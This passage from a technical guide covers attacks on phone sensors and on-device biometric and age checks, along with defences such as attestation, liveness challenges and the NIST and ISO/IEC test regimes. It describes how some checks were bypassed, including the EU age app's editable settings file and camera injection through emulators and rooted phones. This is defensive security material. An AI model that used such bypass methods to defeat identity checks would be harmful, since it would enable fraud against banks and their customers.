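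In *GhostTouch*, Wang, Mitev and colleagues (2022) produced taps and swipes in this way on nine smartphone models, from up to 4 centimetres away. An attacker could hide the equipment under a table on which the victim places the phone face down, so that the victim can't see the screen. The attacker still has to know where the phone lies and what the screen shows.

Some models also use touch data to recognise people by how they type or swipe. The GhostTouch experiments show that an attacker can make a false tap in roughly the right place, but not that an attacker can reproduce a person's habits, which is much harder. A false tap could still press the button that confirms a voice command, so the app should ask for a fingerprint, a face or a passcode instead when an action is expensive or irreversible.

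### How the attacks compare

| Sensor and attack | Access required | Distance | Equipment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer, sound | Near the device, or a sound file played on it | 10 cm in chip tests | Loudspeaker | Strong for older chips, weak for current phones |
| Gyroscope, sound | Near a phone that is lying still | About 0.1–4 m for control | Amplified loudspeaker | Good for six older phones |
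| Camera stabiliser, sound | Near the phone, with a view of the scene | About 10 cm | Amplified loudspeaker | One phone, 12 short videos |
| Location, radio | Within radio range | Tens of metres | Radio transmitter | Good for misleading drivers in a simulator |
| Location, software | Control of the phone | Any | Software | Known method; success depends on the app's checks |
| Fingerprint, artificial print | The phone and a copy of the print | Contact | Mould and casting material | Good for the devices that it fooled |
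| Fingerprint, reader connection | An opened phone | Contact | Custom electronics | Good for the ten models tested |
| Touchscreen, electromagnetic field | A known phone position | Up to 4 cm | Signal source and antenna | Good for taps on nine models, none for imitating a user |

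## Choosing controls that work across sensors

Before choosing a detector for any sensor, a team has to settle where the app makes its final decision. Someone who controls the phone could forge the result of the bank's selfie check without tampering with the sensor, and could do the same with results such as "over 18", "10,000 steps" or "at the workplace".

### Deciding on the phone, on a server or on both

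When the phone's holder is the victim, as with the bill reader or a fall alarm, it is usually best for the app to make its decision on the phone, which keeps the data private. Choosing where to make the decision is harder for selfie checks, age checks and workplace check-ins, because the holder may be the attacker.

According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), an age check on the user's own device adds no new privacy risk, because the device probably has access to the data already. But the service that receives the result cannot tell whether it is valid. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) adds that a phone may be unable to check whether the issuer has revoked an identity document, and may examine the document less thoroughly than a specialised server would. A server can also compare sessions and detect the same face being used under different names.

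Using a server considerably reduces users' privacy. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, point out that the company running an age check receives the user's face, may be able to identify the person by face recognition, and knows which service the person wants to use. Users can't verify that the company deletes the picture. If the company limits repeated attempts, it also has to keep records of people who failed, many of whom will be children.

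Such data does leak. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists a 2024 compromise of an age-check vendor and a 2025 breach at a Discord vendor that exposed images of government identity documents. Discord then introduced a rule in February 2026 that partners must estimate age entirely on the phone. Discord said that Persona, one of its first partners, "did not meet that bar", according to the digital rights group EFF (2026).

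| Where the app decides | What someone who controls the phone can forge | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone | The result | Low, because only the result leaves the phone |
| On a server | The picture or recording, but not the decision | High, because the server receives a face, voice or document |
| On both | Both the phone's result and the data sent to the server, but the two have to agree | As high as for a server whenever the phone sends the data |

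A company that uses both can better protect privacy by requesting the picture in only some sessions. The phone first sends its result and a hash of the picture, a short code that would change if the picture did. The server then decides at random whether to request the picture. The server has to make this choice because a modified phone would never send a suspicious picture. If the server requests the picture in 10% of sessions, someone who forges 20 results has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of receiving at least one request. An attacker who needs to succeed only once has a 90% chance of avoiding a request, so this method is better suited to stopping criminals from creating free accounts in bulk than to protecting bank accounts.

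Zero-knowledge proofs offer another compromise. They let a phone prove a statement to a server without revealing the data behind it, for example that a digital identity card shows an age over 18. In principle, a phone could also prove that a particular model gave a score of 0.93 for a picture the server never sees. But the proof would show only that the phone did the calculation correctly, not that the picture came from the camera.

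### Results forged without fooling a sensor

The European Union's age verification app shows how an attacker can skip a check on the phone. The European Commission launched the app in April 2026, and the security consultant Paul Moore bypassed it in under two minutes. *The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes* (Zukas, 2026), an article for a VPN seller, explains that the app kept settings in a plain-text file that the user could edit. These settings controlled PIN encryption, the count of failed attempts and whether the app required a biometric check, so Moore did not need to fake a face or fingerprint.

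The developers released a fix the next day. SOFX reports that a second researcher, Baptiste Robert, had confirmed to Politico that the biometric bypass was reproducible. According to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, Moore announced in July that he had bypassed a newer version with a browser extension.

These bypasses show that an attacker can disable a local check even in an official app under close public scrutiny. They don't show how many children used the method, or that anyone forged a facial age estimate, because the biometric check in the April case protected access to the app.

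A web face check from the vendor Yoti had a related weakness. Rescorla and colleagues describe how the page detects the face, collects information about the device and protects both with a cryptographic key. The key is in the page's code, which runs on the user's computer, so an attacker who can extract it can sign false data. Researchers found several straightforward vulnerabilities in the design. Disguising the code makes the key harder to find, but Rescorla and colleagues consider this generally ineffective on a device whose owner can run any software.

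### Attestation, step by step

A more reliable design keeps the signing key in hardware that the phone's owner can't read. Google offers attestation to Android apps through Play Integrity, and Apple offers it to iPhone apps through App Attest. The two services differ in detail, but a bank can use either in roughly this way:

1. The bank's server generates a random number, called a challenge, for this session and sends it to the app.

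2. The app combines the challenge with the data it is about to send, such as a score or a picture, and calculates a hash of the two.

3. The app obtains a signed statement that includes the hash. On Android, Google assesses the phone and the app and signs its verdict. On an iPhone, the app signs with a key in protected hardware, which Apple has already certified as belonging to a genuine copy of the app.

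4. The app sends the data and the statement to the server.

5. The server verifies the signature and checks that the challenge is its own, recent and unused. It recalculates the hash from the data it received, and checks that the statement describes an app and a phone that the bank accepts.

The statement contains *h* = *H*(*n*, *d*), where *H* is the hash function, *n* is the challenge and *d* is the data. Reusing yesterday's statement fails because today's *n* is different, and changing a score from 0.12 to 0.97 on its way to the server fails because *d* no longer matches *h*. But if an attacker uses hooking to change the score inside the app before step 2, the hash is computed from the false score and still matches. The bank then depends on the attestation service to detect the modified phone or app.

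The server has to check the signed statement, because if the app does it, an attacker can use hooking to change the answer from "invalid" to "valid". For the same reason, a signed statement is better evidence than an app's own search for signs of tampering. The Android toolkit discovered in August 2026 tries to mislead such searches.

A valid attestation statement shows that a recognised app on an acceptable phone made the request. It doesn't show what was in front of the camera, or even that a particular frame came from the camera. The app receives whatever frame the operating system delivers. On an unmodified phone, that frame normally comes from the camera, so attestation is useful but indirect evidence about the frame.

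Tests by Lavermicocca and colleagues show how much this distinction matters. They tested ten age-check providers used by adult websites, all of which estimate age from a selfie. They tried six kinds of false face on each provider through three routes, with up to three attempts per combination. Every provider failed against at least one combination. Showing the face on a second screen defeated five providers, feeding it into an emulator defeated nine, and replacing the camera's picture on a rooted phone defeated seven.

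Perfect attestation would have stopped the emulators and the rooted phones, but five of the ten providers would still have accepted a face on a screen, because an unmodified phone can film a screen. The test counted one success in three tries as a bypass, so it didn't measure how often each attack worked.

These providers couldn't have added attestation to their web pages. Rescorla and colleagues note that the web has no mechanism for proving that the user's browser and device are unmodified. Google proposed one in 2023 and later abandoned it. A company that needs attestation therefore has to send its users to an app, and some will give up during the switch.

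Attestation also excludes people who install their own version of Android, even for better privacy, because they can't produce a statement that the usual services accept. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that very strict rules could endanger open-source platforms and alternative mobile operating systems. A bank can send these customers to a branch, but a small app may have no alternative to offer them.

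Attestation also usually requires a network connection, so the app loses the on-device model's advantage of working offline. If the attestation service is unavailable, an app that decides immediately must either turn away honest users or let everyone through. If it lets everyone through, an attacker may be able to bypass the check by blocking the connection, so a bank should postpone the decision until the service responds.

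### Protecting the path from sensor to model

Modern phones already send fingerprint data to protected hardware and give the app only the result. A phone maker could treat the camera or microphone the same way. The trusted execution environment (TEE) would take exclusive control of the sensor, which would write its data to memory that the main operating system can't access. The preprocessing, the model and the comparison with the threshold would run inside the TEE, which would then sign the result together with the server's challenge.

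A protected path would block hooking in the app, a virtual camera in the operating system and altered preprocessing, because all three act outside it. However, the path has to cover every step from the sensor to the result. Oesch and colleagues point out that protected hardware can run a model correctly without preventing tampering with the preprocessing before it or the result after it. The connection from the sensor also needs protection, as BrutePrint showed for fingerprint readers.

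Very little published research on on-device AI has this aim. Huang and colleagues' survey lists 26 representative defences and the attacks that each group of them mitigates. All 26 are listed as defences against model theft, and 22 of them are listed only for that. Three tools that disguise the model are also listed as defences against adversarial examples, and one other tool as a defence against changes to the model itself. None of the 26 is listed as a defence against a mask, a virtual camera or interference with a sensor.

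Offline Model Guard and LEAP do more to protect the input than the table suggests. Offline Model Guard processes data from attached sensors inside a protected area of the phone. LEAP runs the model in an isolated environment with exclusive access to the sensors it needs, which keeps a compromised operating system out. Both were designed mainly to protect the model, but they are a useful starting point for protecting the sensor path.

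An app team can't easily adopt either. Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack a widely used, developer-friendly way to run models in a TEE. According to Oesch and colleagues, which sensors a TEE can protect depends on the platform, and most TEEs have little memory. Running a model in a TEE also slows it down. For TZ-LLM, which runs a language model in a TEE, the survey reports that the first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, and later words 1.3% to 4.9% longer. The slowdown may be larger or smaller for a camera model processing 30 frames a second.

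Requiring protected hardware would exclude users whose phones lack it, and most phones currently lack it for camera input. Protected hardware can also fail. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, an attack that broke an earlier TEE by misusing the processor's power controls.

### Signing pictures at the camera

A camera could also prove where a picture came from by signing it before any other software handles it. Firmware in the camera module would hold a secret key and sign each frame together with the server's challenge. A virtual camera wouldn't have the key, so it couldn't produce a valid signature.

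The camera's signature covers the frame's exact pixel values, so if the app crops and shrinks the signed frame *r* to produce the on-device model's input *x* = *g*(*r*), the signature is not valid for *x*. A verifier needs either the original frame, to repeat the preprocessing, or evidence that trusted software performed it. Sending the original frame to a server gives up privacy, and trusted preprocessing requires a TEE or good attestation.

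C2PA is a set of protocols that lets cameras sign photographs and video. Rescorla and colleagues think it may eventually help against injection, but too few devices support it to cover most users. Web browsers also compress the camera's output before sending it, which effectively removes the signed information.

In July 2026, experts at the European Association for Biometrics similarly considered cryptographic attestation in camera firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected, and the experts expect market demand to do more than regulation to change this. An app team should therefore not count on signed frames in a threat record unless the phones it supports already provide them.

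Phone and camera makers would have to do most of the engineering. During the changeover, an app that required signed frames would exclude everyone with an older phone. Different services might also be able to use the signature to recognise the same camera, unless the signature's designers prevented this. If an attacker extracted a signing key, pictures forged with it would look genuine until verifiers stopped accepting that key.

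### Checking whether the sensors agree

An app team can compare sensors with existing hardware. When someone holds a phone for a selfie, small hand movements turn it slightly and shift the background in the picture. In a picture 1,080 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a one-degree turn moves the background by about 16 pixels. The gyroscope should record the same turn at the same time. The movement in a prepared video injected into the app normally doesn't match the gyroscope's readings.

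The app can calculate the phone's rotation from the video and compare it with the gyroscope's readings, using the same cosine similarity as for voiceprints. Suppose the gyroscope records turns of 2, −1 and 3 degrees. If the video also shows 2, −1 and 3, the similarity is 1. If it shows 1, 2 and 0, the similarity is 0, because (2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (3 × 0) = 0. A real check would use many more readings and allow for small timing differences.

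The method is easy to deploy, since Android apps can read the gyroscope without asking for permission. But it doesn't detect an attacker who holds a real phone in front of a screen, because the picture of the screen shifts as a real background would and matches the gyroscope readings. An attacker who controls the phone can also invent gyroscope readings that fit the video.

Honest users can also fail this check. A phone on a stand produces almost no movement to compare, so the check could exclude people who can't hold a phone. Image stabilisation removes some of the shift from the picture, and a loud sound can disturb the gyroscope. A mismatch should therefore lead to an extra check, not an automatic refusal.

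*A-Live* (2026) uses motion differently, by checking the phone's sensor readings for the tiny movements that a living person's muscles produce. In tests on device farms, which are collections of phones operated remotely, it accepted 9 of 61,000 false attempts on Android (0.015%) and none of 40,000 on iPhones. It wrongly rejected 13 of 3,000 genuine attempts on Android (0.43%) and 8 of 2,500 on iPhones (0.32%).

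These very low error rates make the method promising against criminals who run racks of phones to create accounts. They are weaker evidence about an impostor who holds a modified phone while it receives an injected video, because that person's hand supplies real muscle movements. If the 40,000 iPhone trials had been independent, they would support a true error rate below about 0.0075%, but they repeated similar attacks on the same phones, so the true rate could be higher.

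### Random challenges

A random challenge can use the motion sensors as well as head movements and spoken phrases. If the app asks the user to tilt the phone left, the video and the gyroscope must both show the tilt. The server should choose the challenge and set a time limit, since an attacker who controls the phone could make the app choose the same challenge every time.

Lavermicocca and colleagues tested ten providers, two of which used random colour flashes. Neither accepted the false faces supplied through a rooted phone, where the flashes prevented the reuse of recorded video, but both failed in an emulator, where the attackers could alter live video of a real face. One accepted live social media-style filters, and the other accepted both filters and live face swaps.

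Simple filters were the most successful false faces in the study, defeating nine of the ten providers by at least one route. Still pictures and video game characters each defeated four. A filter takes little skill to use, and the person behind it can respond naturally to any challenge. A challenge is therefore weak protection for an age check if the user can put a filter between their face and the model.

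Challenges take time, and each additional request gives honest users another chance to fail. Spoken phrases exclude some people with speech impairments, head movements exclude some people with limited mobility, and flashing colours may be unsafe for people with photosensitive epilepsy. Any alternative an app offers should be equally hard to cheat. If a user can skip the colour test by tapping "I can't do this" and uploading a photograph, an attacker will do the same.

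### A second factor or a human reviewer

A second factor is evidence that doesn't depend on the sensor the attacker has falsified. For an existing customer, it might be a passcode or a separate security key. For a new customer, it might be a code sent to an address the bank has already verified, or a visit to a branch. A second factor works against all three entry points unless the attacker controls it too, so a text message to the same compromised phone adds little.

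How much a check burdens users depends on how often the app asks for it. Rescorla and colleagues argue that age checks need several methods, because some users have no identity document and age estimates from faces are inaccurate near the age limit. But offering an alternative can weaken the system. If a banking app's selfie check rejects a convincing fake video and the app then accepts a credit card number instead, the attacker needs only a stolen card number.

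Human reviewers can notice things that a model hasn't learned to look for, and can help people whom automatic checks reject. However, reviewing the 600 or so honest applicants in 10,000 whom PAD-A 2 would flag would take 50 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers also need to see the face or document, so the picture has to leave the phone.

Human reviewers can also be fooled. They can't see directly how a high-quality injected video reached them, so they should receive the attestation result and other warnings alongside it. The bank also has to guard against dishonest reviewers. Meeting the customer in person at a branch avoids the digital route altogether, but customers who live far away or can't travel may be unable to do this.

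### What the US identity guidelines require

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of Special Publication 800-63A-4, has a section on injected and forged media for services that verify people's identities remotely. A service must meet every requirement marked "SHALL" to conform, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Use technical controls that increase confidence in a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators or jailbroken phones | SHALL |
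| Analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation or forgery | SHALL |
| Test automatic analysis on forged and genuine media; record the forgeries used and the share missed, and give this information on request to organisations that rely on the service | SHALL |
| Add manual reviews to catch errors in the automatic analysis | SHOULD |
| Exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels | SHALL |
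| Use a passive method of detecting forged media whenever the service captures media | SHOULD |
| Authenticate the capture sensor or use device attestation | SHOULD |
| Look for traces of known generative AI and deepfake tools | SHOULD |
| For sessions with a live employee: train staff to notice signs of manipulation, such as delays or inconsistent skin tone | SHALL |
| For sessions with a live employee: include random requests, such as moving an object in front of the face | SHALL |

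NIST requires controls against both false routes and false content, but only recommends attestation. A service could therefore use an app's own jailbreak check as one of its technical controls, even though an attacker may be able to falsify the result. A bank whose customers have a strong incentive to cheat should require attestation even though NIST does not.

A protected channel is necessary because it stops an attacker from replacing a picture between the phone and the server. But if the attacker replaced the picture before the app sent it, the server still receives the false picture.

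The requirement to analyse submitted media is also easier to meet on a server than with an on-device model. If the phone sends only "passed", the service has no picture to examine, so it would have to run the analysis on the phone and find a way to trust the result. NIST doesn't forbid this, but a team that wants to follow the guidelines with an on-device check should work out early how to prove that the analysis took place.

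The section covers identity checks, not step counters, location or voice assistants. Its distinction between checking the route data takes and checking the data's content is still useful for them. For an insurer's step counter, attestation makes invented readings harder to submit, and analysing the readings may reveal that a machine rocked the device to produce them. If neither works well enough, the insurer can limit the reward to make cheating less attractive.

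### Matching the controls to the attacks

The strongest controls against data injection do almost nothing against a mask or a screen. For the bank's selfie check, a sensible combination is to make the decision on the server, attest the phone and app, run a liveness check with a random challenge, and offer a branch visit to people who fail or can't take part.

| Control | Presentation attack | Signal injection | Data injection |
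|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on a server | No | No | Stops a forged result, but not a false picture or recording |
| Phone and app attestation | No | No | Often, if the attacker has to modify the phone or app |
| Protected path through a TEE | No | No | Yes, for changes made outside the TEE |
| Signing at the sensor | No | No | Yes, if the verifier can also trust the preprocessing |
| Virtual-camera detection | No | No | Only for that route, and not reliably |
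| Liveness check or analysis of content | Often, but results vary greatly by product | Rarely | Sometimes; misses genuine footage |
| Filter or barrier built into the sensor | No | Yes, for the physical effect it blocks | No |
| Comparison between sensors | Rarely | Sometimes, if the attack affects only one sensor | Sometimes, unless the attacker falsifies both |
| Random challenge | Stops recordings, but not a live imitation | Sometimes, if the attacker can't see or hear the challenge | Stops recordings, but not live alteration |
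| Independent second factor | Yes, unless the attacker has it too | Yes, unless the attacker has it too | Yes, unless the attacker has it too |
| Human review | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

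## Testing the controls and rating the attacks

A control that works in principle can fail in a particular app, so a team has to test it in its own app, on the phones its customers use. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing for presentation attacks, and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers testing for data injection. An international standard for data injection, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. The third entry point, signal injection, has no published test method, so a team concerned about it has to design its own tests.

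### What each standard tests

Under ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the second edition of 30107-3, a laboratory shows each kind of fake to the sensor many times and counts how often the fake is accepted. It reports error rates, which are APCER and BPCER for a detector or IAPAR for a complete system. The standard sets no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully say that a laboratory tested its product to 30107-3 even if the product did badly. A buyer therefore has to ask for the rates.

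The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, has no error rate for injection attacks. An attack counts as discovered if it succeeds once and as exploitable if it succeeds again. The laboratory then scores the attack's difficulty, and the product fails if the score is within the range that the test level covers.

If a fake gets through twice in 100 attempts in a presentation test, the APCER is 2%, which is better than most products achieved in the US government's 2025 test. In an injection test, a product can fail with the same result. The stricter rule makes some sense because an attacker can resend a working file unchanged, whereas a mask sits and catches the light slightly differently each time.

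Both injection documents exclude presentation attacks, and neither covers the evaluation of cryptographic parts such as secure elements. Passing a test based on either one is therefore no evidence that the app can detect a face shown on a screen or that its attestation keys are safe.

CEN, the European standards committee, approved the specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* in October 2024 and published it that November. The Swedish edition is dated 2026, but it is probably the national adoption of the 2024 text, because the Swedish standards institute lists it as edition 1 with the same scope. A certificate that names the 2026 edition is therefore unlikely to refer to a newer test.

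The specification is also provisional. It is initially valid for three years, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European Standard. Slovakia's edition gives November 2026 as the deadline for comments. In June 2026, ISO still listed its own *Biometric data injection attack detection* as a working draft whose comment period had closed.

Laboratories already sell injection tests. In June, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the laboratory iBeta, announced testing up to the highest level of the European specification. It also said that ISO planned to publish its own standard in 2027.

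*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its test of remote identity checks to AI-generated documents and deepfakes. The announcement came in September, and no results had appeared by early December. The 2025 results remain the best public comparison of liveness checks, but they cover only fakes shown to a camera.

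### The draft's three test levels

The ISO/IEC draft defines three levels of injection test. These are its figures from April 2025, which the final standard may change.

| Level | Kinds of false content | Injection routes | Time | Attacks the product must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment by the developer, or two to three days at a laboratory | Scores up to 19 |
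| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Scores up to 39 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | Every attack the laboratory considers practical |

A "kind" is content from one production method, such as face videos made with the same deepfake program. The test must include some kinds and routes that are not listed in the product's security target, the document that describes the product, the threats and the defences. The developer may write this document, so the rule stops a vendor from limiting the test to attacks it has prepared for.

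The Basic level involves no actual attacks. A vendor that advertises "conformity at Basic level" may have assessed itself.

At the Substantial level, the 25 days include doing the paperwork and making the false content. If a laboratory tries 10 kinds of content by two routes, it has 1.25 days for each of the 20 combinations. In a test of this length, it can't find an attack that takes longer than 25 person-days to develop. Borgogno and Bernardo worked for eight months and found bypasses in all 13 of the financial apps and biometric kits they examined.

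If the laboratory can't get any file into the app in the time allowed, it doesn't have to make false content, so a product can pass without any test of its deepfake detection. That verdict is reasonable for the product as a whole, but a bank should ask what the laboratory tested, because someone may later find a way to get files into the app, leaving the deepfake detector as the only defence.

Under the draft, a product can also pass a Substantial test despite a successful attack if the attack scores 40 or more. Such an attack counts as a residual risk. The laboratory's report is meant to be public, but the developer can keep it private. A buyer should ask for the report, and in particular for any successful attacks classed as residual risks.

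The upper limit of the High level is less settled. Biometric Update quotes David Yambay of iBeta as believing that a Level 3 test covers scores up to 49. The ISO/IEC draft has no such limit, so a buyer should check which range a High certificate covers.

### How the difficulty score works

The draft divides an attack into two phases. Discovery means building the attack and making it work once. Exploitation means repeating it under real conditions, using the tools and instructions from discovery. The laboratory scores each phase on seven criteria and adds up all the scores.

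| Criterion | Marks for discovery | Marks for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / 3 days / 7 days / 25 days / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 6 / 10 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layperson / proficient / expert / several kinds of expert | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
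| Equipment: standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke items | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 4 / 6 / 10 |
| Access to the product: easy / moderate / difficult | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data: not needed or easy / moderate / difficult | 0 / 4 / 8 | 0 / 4 / 8 |
| Supervision: none / a trained person watching remotely | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 |

Totals of 0 to 9 receive "No rating", 10 to 19 "Basic", 20 to 29 "Enhanced Basic", 30 to 39 "Moderate/Substantial", and 40 or more "High". The laboratory can also judge an attack "not practical", for example because the equipment would cost far more than the attacker could gain.

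Suppose a proficient attacker, someone familiar with products of this type, needs two days to get a saved video of a victim into an app. Another proficient attacker then repeats the attack in half a day. Discovery scores 2 for time and 2 for expertise, and exploitation scores 3 for time and 2 for expertise, for a total of 9.

The remaining five criteria each add 0 in both phases. The attackers used only public information and an ordinary phone. Anyone can download the app and try as often as they like. The victim's face is on social media, which the draft counts as easy access, and nobody supervises the check. The total therefore stays at 9, which means "No rating".

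Now suppose a live face swap takes an expert 20 days to build and a proficient attacker half a day to repeat. The sum is 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 16. If the other five criteria are the same as before, the total stays at 16, which is rated "Basic".

A high score means a difficult attack. "No rating" describes the easiest attacks, which a product must stop at every level. A product that let either of these two attacks succeed would fail a Substantial or High test.

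The other criteria can change the rating. If a trained employee watched each session remotely, supervision would add 2 + 3 = 5 marks, raising the totals to 14 and 21. If the laboratory could make the face swap work only after the developer had switched off a critical defence, such as virtual-camera detection, difficult access would add 4 + 4 = 8 marks, raising the face swap's total from 16 to 24.

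Scoring the phases separately also gives a fairer picture of attacks that are slow to build but quick to repeat. The phone described earlier took 40 hours, or five working days, to prepare and ten minutes for each attempt, so it would score 3 for discovery time and 0 for exploitation time. If a proficient attacker prepared it and a layperson used it, expertise would add only 2, for a total of 5.

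#### Using the score for other sensors

The score applies to biometric data injection, which according to Carta, who edits both documents, includes injected voices, irises and fingerprints as well as faces. The draft therefore covers a cloned voice supplied to a speaker-recognition model as a file, but not the same voice played through a loudspeaker, or ultrasonic commands. Because the draft counts behavioural characteristics as biometric, it also covers motion readings injected into a model that recognises people, although none of its examples involve motion. It does not cover invented readings for a step counter or sound that shakes the motion sensor. A team can use the scale for other attacks, but should label the results as its own estimates and not as ISO/IEC ratings.

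Two of the criteria also fit badly when the attack is on someone else's phone. "Access to the product" measures how hard it is to obtain the app, which may be free to download, rather than how hard it is to get near the victim. "Supervision" counts a trained guard or employee, but not an owner who may notice the screen light up. The borrowed score will usually make such an attack look too easy, so the record should also describe in words the access the attack needs.

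### What test counts can show

#### How many failed attacks are enough?

NIST requires remote identity services that collect biometrics to have an IAPAR below 0.07, meaning that the complete system accepts fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. Meeting this limit doesn't satisfy the separate requirements for injection and forged media.

NIST's requirement doesn't give a number of attempts, but a team can calculate a sensible minimum. If the true acceptance rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

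(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that accepts 7% of attacks (*p* = 0.07) has a 0.93⁴² = 4.7% chance of stopping 42 in a row (*n* = 42). If 42 attempts all fail, the true acceptance rate is therefore below 7% at 95% confidence. With 41 attempts, the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit needed for 95% confidence.

Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. Ten attempts without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. One success in 42 attempts is a measured rate of 2.4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11%. A team that sees one success needs at least 66 attempts in total to stay below the limit at the same confidence. The team should set the number of attempts before starting, because a tester who keeps adding attempts until the result looks good will pass too many products.

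These calculations apply to one kind of fake at a time. As with APCER, a laboratory can't combine ten attempts with each of ten kinds into one result, because a good overall result can hide one kind that often gets through.

The attempts also have to be independent, which 42 attempts with one silicone mask are not. They only show how the system responds to that mask, probably on the same wearer in the same room. Another mask by the same maker might have more realistic eyes and give different results.

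A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per mask and *ρ* measures how strongly attempts with the same mask agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If *ρ* is 0.3, 42 attempts with one mask count as only about three independent ones, and the true rate could be as high as 61%. Six masks with seven attempts each count as about 15, which lowers the upper limit to 18%. Making more masks helps far more than repeating attempts with the same one, though masks are also the expensive part of the test.

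A team can spread its attempts over several faces, phone models, operators and lighting conditions at less cost. NIST also requires biometric tests under conditions substantially similar to real use, including the devices users will have.

#### Honest users

The ISO/IEC draft requires at least 300 genuine transactions and recommends a maximum BPCER of 15%. This limit is generous, since a product could reject one genuine customer in seven and still meet it.

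Three hundred transactions also leave considerable uncertainty. If the product flags 6 of them, its measured BPCER is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%, even if every transaction came from a different person. The team would learn less from repeated transactions by a few volunteers.

Comparing groups of users takes many more test attempts. NIST allows a face matcher's error rate for any demographic group to be at most 25% higher than its overall rate. In NIST's example, a matcher that fails to recognise 0.6% of genuine users overall may fail for at most 0.75% of a group. Measuring a rate of 0.75% to within 0.15 percentage points takes about 12,700 independent attempts by members of that group. A bank can't get that many from a few office volunteers, so it should ask the vendor for large independent tests and then monitor its own rejection rates.

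#### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. For example, if 1% of 10,000 sessions are attacks, a detector with an APCER of 10% and an assumed BPCER of 2% would correctly flag 90 attacks and wrongly flag 198 genuine sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
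| Total | 10,000 | 288 | 9,712 |

Of the 288 alarms, 90 (31%) are real. If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions, the detector would raise 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4% would be real. The detector is no worse in the second case, but a larger share of its alarms is false, so the bank has more reason to respond with an extra check than with a refusal.

The 2% matters as much as the share of attacks. At the same APCER, the detector in the virtual-camera study would raise about seven times as many false alarms. If the bank knows only that its BPCER is between 0.7% and 4.3%, it should expect anywhere from about 70 to 430 false alarms, which makes it hard to decide how many reviewers to hire.

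Counting only the ten accepted attacks may also underestimate the damage, because attackers try again. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Limiting attempts can therefore help as much as a better detector, and it costs less.

### One banking app from start to finish

Suppose a bank has an app with three features that depend on sensors. All the details here are invented.

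- An on-device model checks a new customer's face through the front camera. If the check succeeds and the face matches an identity document, the bank opens an account.
- Customers can pay by voice. One on-device model recognises the command and another recognises the speaker.
- A third model recognises the customer by how the phone moves as they hold it and type. The bank plans to let a good motion score replace the passcode for payments under $50.

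The main attacker of the face check is an impostor using their own phone. For voice payments, the main attackers are someone near the customer and a fraudster who uses the customer's stolen login on another phone. For the motion model, they are the same fraudster and a thief who has snatched the customer's phone while it was unlocked. Each of these five pairs of feature and attacker has three entry points, which gives 15 candidate records.

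The team can dismiss some attacks with one sentence each. Radio interference with a phone camera produces stripes, not a convincing face. Nobody has shown that sound can make a moving phone's motion sensors reproduce its owner's movement patterns. Malware that could replace the microphone's recording on a customer's phone could probably also tap the payment buttons, so an attacker would have little reason to fake the audio.

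Eight records are worth setting out in full, each with a score given as discovery marks plus exploitation marks. Only the injected face swap, the voice file and the copied motion readings fall within the scope of the ISO/IEC draft, so the other five scores are estimates on its scale. The three in-scope scores are also only predictions at this stage, because a laboratory rates attacks that have worked.

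#### The face check

| | Face swap shown on a screen | Silicone mask | Face swap injected live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Impostor with their own phone | Impostor with their own phone | Impostor with their own phone |
| Entry point | Presentation attack | Presentation attack | Data injection |
| Consequence | Account in a victim's name; easy to repeat with new victims | Account in a victim's name; each victim needs a new mask | Account in a victim's name; one prepared phone serves for many victims |
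| Score | 5 + 2 = 7 | 17 + 6 = 23 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| Control | Liveness check that looks for screens; two attempts | Liveness check; two attempts | Attestation verified on the server; analysis of the video |
| Owner | Head of identity checks | Head of identity checks | Head of mobile security |
| Test | At least 42 attempts, over many faces, screens and phones | Six or more masks on several wearers | Laboratory test at the Substantial level |
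| Remaining risk | A sharper screen or a better swap | A good mask of one valuable target | A route that the attestation does not cover |

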